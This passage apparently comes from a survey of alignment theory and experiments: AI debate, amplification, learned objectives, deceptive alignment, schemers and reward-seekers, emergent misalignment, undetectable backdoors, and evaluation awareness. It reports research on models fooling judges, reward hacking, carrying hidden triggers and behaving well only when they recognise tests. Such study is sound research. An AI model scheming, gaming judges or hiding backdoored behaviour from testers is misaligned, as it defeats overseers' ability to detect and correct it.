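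The proof uses a low-regret learning algorithm to construct Bob, correcting his probabilities whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could run this algorithm, because each correction requires access to the right answers. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him another way.

The stability assumption replaces the written-out argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A proof that needs all of its 99 steps has ρ = 99. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1/99 chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails. Suppose instead that the claim is "most of the 99 studies support this drug" and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority,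 so ρ is about 4.

An honest Alice with a correct but unstable argument may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. They suggest that debaters could submit mathematical claims as machine-checkable proofs and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found the error and corrected the definition.

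#### Attacking the structure of the argument

The guarantee still holds only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with a simpler protocol.

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to those answers. If the figure exceeds an agreed ρ, Alice loses at once.
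3. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that the same calculation supplies, and they repeat the process on it.
4. A human judges the last subclaim.

If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 statements must be false. Bob doesn't need to know which studies are flawed, because he can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of finding a false statement. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, he objects that the argument is too sensitive, because a single mistake would reverse the majority.

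If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64. At that rate, 300 debates would catch her at least once with a probability of about 99%, whereas checking every endpoint of a tree with 99 branches at each level would take nearly a million judgments. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, but she must be able to answer every subclaim.

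Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only as a black box. When even the best way of splitting a question has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, and its endpoints are all different questions, any reliable checker needs a number of judgments proportional to ρᵈ. Any improvement would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgments. Christiano had observed that all his proposals treat human judgment as a black box, and the theorem shows how many judgments this can require. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could use human judgment as if they could read its program, but they leave open whether a weaker relaxation of the black-box assumption would help.

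### Debate experiments

In the theorems, the human always judges the last small claim correctly. Real judges have prejudices and limited patience, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol doesn't solve.

Debate has had some of its clearest successes when the debaters can show the judge something it couldn't otherwise see. Irving and colleagues had two agents argue about which digit an image showed, revealing single pixels to a classifier that acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels. Elasky and colleagues describe later reading comprehension experiments in which debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage, but helped less when they could. Some of the benefit therefore came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

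#### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In the debate, a second copy of the stronger model also said whether it agreed and argued for its view. The tests used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

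| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
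| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

How far the judge trails the critic at solving problems doesn't predict whether the critic helps. A critic helped one judge that was 8.5 points behind but not another that was 13.2 points behind. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise, from only five pairings, that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken.

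Most of the improvement came from judges who stopped accepting wrong answers. Rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single critique accounted for nearly all of the gain. A judge with one critique is close to the smallest case of amplification, in which a limited overseer makes one call to a stronger model. The results suggest that even this case fails when the overseer trusts the model's answer without checking it.

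#### Training with debate

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do worse once training rewards the debaters for convincing it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model that solved 66.7% of the test problems. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

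Adding a critic, played by the same model and rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than accuracy staying near its peak, because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody has the true answers. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of argument compensated for this.

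The critic also learned to exploit the judge. The judge favoured long texts, so in early runs the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think a critic will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict it. Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, as they describe it, supports this view, because the solver's accuracy also rose there while the critic won with spurious objections. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie therefore held in this experiment only after the researchers had adjusted the rules to suit the judge.

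#### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people with prior opinions. Across five experiments, 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each.

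Participants who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while those who questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, which exaggerates the difference in gains, and 57.6% is not far above chance. But the debate group's improvement is encouraging, since half of the arguments they read were for a false statement.

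AI judges benefited less. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a change that could be due to chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma answered most questions correctly before the debate but did about as well as guessing afterwards. This matters for Kenton's kind of training, where a weaker model has to judge because people can't read every debate.

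Sincerity may give a debater some advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that, on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for the side they already favoured. Those questions have no agreed right answer, so the result provides little evidence about whether true claims win.

#### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges, which bears on whether voting can correct errors. With human votes combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

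Some AI panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others combined several different models. Increasing the size of a panel from three to seven made no significant difference, but its composition mattered more. After discussing a debate, mixed panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one in the panels of copies, but more likely to abandon a wrong one in the mixed panels.

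These experiments don't measure how often copies of a model make the same mistake without being told to, because the researchers instructed some of the judges to hold false beliefs. They also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the variety of models may be only part of the reason those panels did better.

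## What a performance guarantee leaves open about the model

A debate judge checks whether an answer is good, and most tests of an AI system do the same. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano about amplification, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that safety requires more than this. Developers can train a system for some property X that they know how to test, but they need a system optimised only for X, and they have no comparable test for whether training has also optimised it for something else.

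His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can run it, check that it solves the cubes and count the moves. But a program that passes these checks could also manipulate the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals, and the developer would discover this only if they thought to look for it.

An ability specification has the same gap, because it sets a minimum level of performance and permits anything that doesn't push performance below it. Yudkowsky expected this to matter in a race between developers, because a careless team could start training on the test at once, while a careful team would first have to solve new research problems. He thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years to development.

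An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would leave nothing open, since it would have that person's properties and no others. Amplification interested Yudkowsky for this reason, but he considered exact imitation harder than superior performance. It would be harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from the master Shuusaku's than to build one that beats him. Weaker standards of imitation quickly lose this protection, because a system that only has to pass for human in conversation may have any harmful property that people can't detect.

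Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said that his approach didn't depend on it. He described the problem differently, saying that training on X produces an agent optimised only for X, but that the agent may itself be optimising for Y, so its actions serve both. He proposed two remedies. First, a smarter overseer with insight into the agent's reasoning would look for harmful effects that the agent's actions had been optimised to produce. Second, developers would look for situations in which the agent was likely to cause harm, or try to understand it well enough to see that it wouldn't. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. The first remedy and much of the second require access to the agent's internals, which a programmer with only a sealed box and a contract doesn't have.

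Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether safety carries over from the parts of a system to the whole. Yudkowsky imagined good people operating the parts of a computer by hand, each following rules about which symbol to write. Nobody would know what the computer was calculating, so their goodness would not influence the result. Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from particular optimisation pressures, and he wanted to build weak agents without those pressures and then combine them without introducing any. He accepted that aligned agents could still end up running an optimiser that none of them understood, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He hoped experiments on simple tasks would show whether people can divide up intellectual work without creating such an optimiser.

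### Learned objectives

A specification also leaves open what a model does on inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a bank's model takes 20 yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant and answers "approve" or "reject". There are 1,048,576 possible applicants, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules for judging them. If the bank tests 1,000 applicants and the model is right every time, 2^1,047,576 rules still fit the results. Christiano's contracts cover every applicant, but the bank can't confirm from a sample that its model meets them. The model's behaviour on other applicants depends on what kind of rule training tends to produce, since training doesn't pick one of the remaining rules at random.

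Training searches for network weights that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, examines the possibility that the resulting model may run its own search, for actions that achieve some goal. That goal only has to produce the right behaviour on the training inputs. Suppose a developer trains a model to get ambulances to patients quickly, using records from a year with no roadworks, when the shortest route was always the fastest. A model whose goal is the shortest distance would score as well as one whose goal is the shortest time. When roadworks begin, the first model would still plan the shortest route skilfully, but it would send ambulances through roadworks that delay them.

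In a more serious case, the model understands that it is in training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses the 2019 paper's term, deceptive alignment, for a model that reasons about its training objective and performs well on it unless there are clues that training has ended. Such a model could score perfectly in training and behave very badly afterwards. More training of the same kind wouldn't correct it, because it already behaves in training as the developers want.

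Researchers often divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that would be safe for a model to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting the model to pursue it. Alex Turner objects that this turns one hard problem into two harder ones. Developers would have to write an objective that stays safe when a powerful system optimises it, and then make a network adopt exactly that objective. He thinks they need to do neither, because a training signal is a tool for shaping a model and doesn't have to describe what the model should want. For instance, a school can use marks to help pupils become curious without wanting them to care only about marks.

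Turner objects to a way of solving the problem, so one can accept the objection and still worry about the ambulance model. Whether or not the training signal describes the right goal, several different motives could produce the same behaviour in training, and developers need to know which one the model has.

### Motives that fit the same training

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a way to list candidate motives. They treat a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour, so we should expect patterns that cause their own selection. To judge a possible motive, they graph what the model's actions cause and ask how far acting on that motive would lead to it having influence once the model is in use.

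Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing test cases and for a good score from a second model that rates its work. Some of the test cases are wrong. Three kinds of motive could lead the agent to earn the maximum reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer has a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and performs well because being selected will help it achieve that goal.
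- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing test cases (including the wrong ones) and pleasing the model that rates the code.

All three write the same code in training but may behave very differently afterwards. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with power, so a schemer will probably seek power when it has the chance. Mallen and Shlegeris consider fitness-seekers more controllable, since they may keep responding to whatever the developers reward. A kludge could do almost anything, depending on its parts, and might keep behaving as it did in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up post, applies this to reward hacking. A competent model that cheats to get reward will look for new ways to get it as its abilities grow. A model that has only picked up cheating habits suited to its training tasks is less likely to try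 a strategy unlike any it has used before.

The motive the developers intended, following their instructions, is missing from the list. An agent with that motive would decline to satisfy a faulty test, so it would earn less reward than one that satisfied it. Developers can correct the reward or change the instructions so that the rewarded behaviour no longer violates them. Anthropic researchers changed the instructions in one experiment by telling the model that cheating was acceptable.

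Developers can test for some of these motives by rewarding them differently. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers make a credible offer of high reward for harmful behaviour. An agent that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then train the tendency away. An agent with the intended motive should refuse, but so should one that wants influence after release. The test therefore catches reward-seekers but doesn't distinguish good agents from ones that want influence after release. Rejecting every model that fails such tests could even favour schemers, because they want to be released and so have a reason to look acceptable. Supervising each step, as MONA does, also doesn't reduce a schemer's advantage, because a schemer will do whatever the developers reward.

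Fitness alone is not enough to predict which motive training will produce. Far more long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are ways of seeking reward, which is a reason to expect schemers. But a schemer has to work out why good performance serves its goal, and training may favour a model that is faster because it skips this step. Habits that apply only in particular situations are faster still, though they help less on new kinds of task. Mallen and Shlegeris don't attach probabilities to these considerations. They also note that today's models are far from maximally fit. Many never discover some of the ways they could cheat during training, and so stay closer to their pretrained behaviour.

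A performance guarantee also leaves open whether training changed the model's goals or its beliefs. Suppose training penalises an honest coding agent for refusing to hard-code the expected answer into its program. Training might make the agent want to cheat, or it might make the agent believe that the developers wanted the answer hard-coded. The two agents would behave alike until somebody convinced them that the developers didn't want this.

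The framework also leaves out how a model's motives might change as it reflects on them. The 2026 post concedes that such reflection may be the main cause of AI motives. The order of events in training may also matter. If developers catch and penalise a particular cheat early on, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. The framework is therefore better at showing that a good score is compatible with several motives than at predicting which one a developer will get. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* concludes that models may pass behavioural tests while keeping misaligned drives, if training improves their results without changing their motives.

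### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, the effect that Betley and colleagues found in their insecure-code experiment, is evidence that training on one kind of input can change behaviour on quite different ones. The trained model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of the unrelated questions, and the original GPT-4o gave none. (They selected the questions to reveal the effect, so the rate doesn't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.)

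Christiano's contract for an online learner wouldn't have excluded this result, because it only requires guesses as good as Hugh's. If the next item is another request for code, the contract rules out a learner that writes secure code, because the code in the examples is insecure. If the next item is a question about what the assistant would do as ruler of the world, the contract requires a good guess at how the source of the examples would answer. Hugh has just read thousands of cases of that source betraying its users, so he might well guess a malicious answer.

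A batch guarantee covers new inputs from the training distribution, so it would apply only to further requests for code. To exclude the malicious answers to other questions, a developer would have to supply examples of good answers to those questions or add a separate requirement about them. The developer would also have to know that coding examples could affect those answers.

A test can miss such a change. Anyone who tested Anthropic's reward-hacking model only in chat after its safety training would have thought the problem was solved. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. Its answers to other questions were misaligned when the trigger was present but looked normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed the problem.

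### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical number of queries will let a tester find a backdoor's trigger. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company adds a backdoor, so that a customer who pays the company can change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, and be sure of approval.

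The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer when the small details of an application contain a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ. If a valid signature had to match a particular 128-bit string, for example, a trillion trillion random queries would have about one chance in 340 trillion of finding it. The theorem also covers testers who choose their queries cleverly.

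It isn't clear whether such a model would meet Christiano's contract, under which a box's judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. The company can predict exactly when the box will be wrong, but nobody else can. If the contract rules out errors that at least one party can predict, the box violates it and the bank can't find out. If it rules out only errors that the bank can predict, the box satisfies it, but the company can still sell dishonest borrowers a way to exploit the box's errors.

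The second construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who can read the whole model and its training data. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple methods, random Fourier features and a network with one hidden layer, but not for large language models. Their proofs rely on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

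"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers how a bank that hires a company to train its loan model could protect itself without detecting a backdoor. The bank could demand a proof that the company ran the training correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Training the model a little further might not help, since a backdoor based on signatures can survive it. The bank could also add random noise to each application before judging it, but this works only if it knows roughly how large the changes that trigger the backdoor are, and too much noise makes the model useless for honest applicants.

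#### Checking one input at a time

A defender may not need to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to notice when an input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
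3. The attacker builds an altered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to work out which. She can read the model's complete description.

The random trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could take two models that rarely disagree and call either of them the original, and the defender could only guess which it was.

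With unlimited computation, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible pattern of answers, and for neural networks it is roughly similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several fresh models, each on a new sample of the suspect model's answers, and raises the alarm if their majority vote disagrees with the suspect model on the input she was given.

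Suppose d is a million and the altered model differs on one input in a billion. The defender can use samples of about 200 million inputs. Each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing an altered answer, and a fresh model trained on a clean sample is wrong on at most one input in 200. If enough fresh models vote, she wins at least about 98.5% of the time. This is computationally impractical because the learning method in the proof runs in exponential time. However, an efficient defence of the same kind exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn.

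For more expressive classes, there may be no efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove that none exists for polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, under two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient obfuscator exists. The obfuscator rewrites circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random, changes its answer on the trigger alone, and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even though she has the complete circuit and is looking at the trigger.

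A defender can do much better if the model has a simple structure. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. A backdoor must affect only very few inputs, so an input that triggers it usually follows an exceptionally long path through the tree. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than one chance in a million of reaching an endpoint 30 or more tests deep. A defender who sees such a long path can flag the input without running the tree on any other input.

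#### From backdoors to deceptive models

ARC studied backdoors because a deceptively aligned model resembles a backdoored one. A robustly aligned model corresponds to the original model, a deceptively aligned model to the backdoored version, and a clue that training has ended to the backdoor trigger. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) motivates the work by saying that current alignment methods are good at optimising average performance on the training distribution but don't provide good worst-case guarantees.

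The requirement that ε be small is probably met here, because training would correct a deceptive model that misbehaved on many training inputs. But ARC doubts that the defence by retraining and voting would transfer. That defence works because the trigger is random, so a small sample probably contains none of the altered inputs. A deceptive model would instead choose when to misbehave by careful reasoning. Training fresh models might also produce the same deception again.

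ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the exact construction in the impossibility proof. But most trained networks are hard to understand, so a less precise kind of obfuscation is plausible. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can observe the whole training process. In the proof, the defender could find the trigger easily if she had the key the attacker used to build the circuit.

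These theorems show that a developer can't rely on a general method for certifying models from their answers alone, and that even access to the weights may not be enough. A safety argument has to use some further fact, such as the model's structure or how the developer trained it. The theorems don't estimate how often training produces a deceptive model.

### When ability does constrain the inside

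Good enough performance on a broad enough range of tasks can still reveal something about what a model contains. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that achieves many multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean by it an estimate of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

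They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Given only the agent's choices, one can then compute an estimate of P whose error is at most

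√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a warehouse robot has to push a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways, by having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes or by having it open more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these. A perfect robot bets on "more than k" when k is 69 or lower and on "at most k" when k is 70 or higher. The researcher raises k until the choice changes, and so learns that the probability is about 0.7 without pushing the door or looking inside the robot.

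In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) counts such a goal as having depth 201, because each push adds two steps and the opening move adds one. If the robot achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the formula limits the error to about 0.05. Goals a hundred times as deep would reduce this limit to about 0.005. Even a fairly unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals, because a larger n compensates for a larger δ.

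The formula is less informative about rare events. If the door falls off its hinges once in 1,000 pushes, the error at depth 201 could be 0.0033, more than three times that probability. A robot could meet the guarantee with a model that contains almost no information about this kind of accident, which might be the one its owner cares about most.

Agents that pursue only immediate results may not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on goals about the next state gives no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a black box whose performance guarantee covers only such one-step tasks.

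In a test of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. Cifuentes has since extended the theorem to agents that act randomly and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that act randomly, the success rate must be more than half the best possible, and the estimate is less precise.

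This theorem shows how to recover information from queries alone. It is compatible with the results on backdoors because the two rest on different assumptions. Richens and colleagues assume a guarantee that the agent performs well on every relevant goal, which makes its choices informative. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a tester who wants to know whether such a guarantee is true.

The theorem also doesn't identify the agent's goal, because the goal is one of its inputs. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues recover a world model from a policy and a goal. The recovered model describes the environment, and they note that its existence doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan.

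A guarantee with δ = 0.01 also allows an agent to abandon its instructions and do something else in one run out of 100. An agent can achieve a goal such as "eventually reach the loading bay" by any route, including one that damages everything on the way. Its world model would have to include the more common kinds of damage, at least approximately, but the guarantee doesn't require the agent to avoid them.

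## Carrying a result over to a trained model

A theorem about a box applies to a real system only if the system meets every premise. One premise is that the trained model performs as well as the theorem assumes. Another, which proofs often leave unstated, is that the box receives certain inputs, returns certain outputs and has no other contact with the world. A developer who wants to rely on the theorem has to check both.

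### Agents inside the world they act on

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his head a complete model of every game he might be playing. He never needs to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so no complete model of it will fit in her head. She is made of the same materials as everything else, so the world can alter her, and her own decision is one of the facts she has to reason about.

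AIXI resembles Alexei, the agent in *Embedded Agency* who is separate from the world he acts on. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and it is not itself computable, so a world containing a second AIXI would not be among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that theorems assuming realisability, which requires the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, would not apply there.

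The limit on a predictor's total loss still holds without realisability, but Demski and Garrabrant note that its probabilities may oscillate forever or be badly calibrated, and that its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong. Low total loss is therefore not enough for a proposal that uses the predictor to find out a hidden fact, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The optimality results that Demski and Garrabrant know of for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realisability.

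An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can also make mistakes that Alexei can't. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. It knows its own source code and looks for proofs about what each choice would earn. It takes the $5 if it proves that doing so earns more, and otherwise takes the $10.

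If the agent proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

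The example shows that approximating AIXI more closely would not solve every problem an agent like Emmy has, since AIXI never faces this one. It doesn't predict what a trained model will do, because nobody builds AI systems that choose this way.

The most direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations, as a single sequence. Theorists had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove one failure in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their environment has two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. A person would notice the rule after a few presses, but for some sequences of presses the predictor never becomes reliably confident of it.

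Those sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one through its own choices. They also show that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 restores learning in any deterministic environment, but whether it does so in random environments is still open. They prefer another approach, in which the agent's hypotheses can include agents like itself, though that agent also needs unlimited computation.

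### Learners that change their own inputs

Ordinary software can break the boundary too. Suppose a news service scores its recommender on how well it predicts what readers will click. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by making readers easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a learner would discover the second method.

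In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Raising the prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, doing so removes an average squared error of 1 at the next step.

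A learner trained by ordinary gradient descent almost always predicted zero, as intended, because each update only reduced the error of the present prediction. The researchers then kept the same measure of success but added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and occasionally replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now made the bad prediction, which increased their present error but benefited them later.

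A second test used an agent meant to maximise only its present reward. It played a repeated game against its own previous move, in which defecting earned an extra 0.5 immediately but reduced the next round's reward by 1. The outer loop again produced agents that gave up reward now for more later. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, sometimes did this without an outer loop, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it rarely changed its move, it usually cooperated twice in a row, and it credited the present move with reward that the previous one had earned.

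Christiano's scheme for reinforcement learners assumes that the box never gives up reward in one episode to earn more in another. These tests show that a developer can't establish this just by setting the algorithm to ignore later rewards. Bengio and colleagues have good reason to prohibit selecting Predictors by their results after release, since that selection would act as an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This worked well in the two small tests but not in a simulated news service, where articles changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. There, the outer loop increased the shift in readers only when the learners predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so a developer who tested only weak learners would have missed the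 effect.

Even a learner with no such incentive may change the data it meets. A standard batch guarantee treats the data distribution as fixed, whereas *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution that appears after a model with parameters θ is released. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for cases where predictions affect the people in the sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, an app's predictions come true for its existing users, whom the developer can observe, and fail for everyone else. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

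A safety argument that relies on copies of a model making independent errors, or on two debaters opposing each other, also needs evidence that the systems can't communicate outside the permitted channel.

### Measuring an ability

A contract describes how well a system performs, whereas a test shows how well it performed with a particular prompt, set of tools, number of attempts and marking scheme. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to use an ability it has, can greatly change the result. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 5%, while one who allows 50 independent attempts and can recognise a right answer will report 92%.

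Which figure to use depends on the argument. If a developer claims that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, the relevant figure is the 92%, since a patient user could get the same result. The 5% matters when a program calls the model once and relies on the answer, as in Christiano's constructions.

The tester also has to decide what counts as success. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave figures of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and doesn't regard these figures as robust, but they show how much the result can depend on the scoring rule. Counting cheating as success credits the model with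 tasks it never did, while counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly.

Some models can also detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, according to evidence cited by Bengio and colleagues. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test questions as tests and always behaves well on those, but misbehaves on 10% of the rest. The tester will observe misbehaviour 1% of the time. In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate will be 10%. Asking more questions of the same kind will make the tester's estimate of 1% more precise, but won't bring it closer to 10%.

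### A failure of transfer in cryptography

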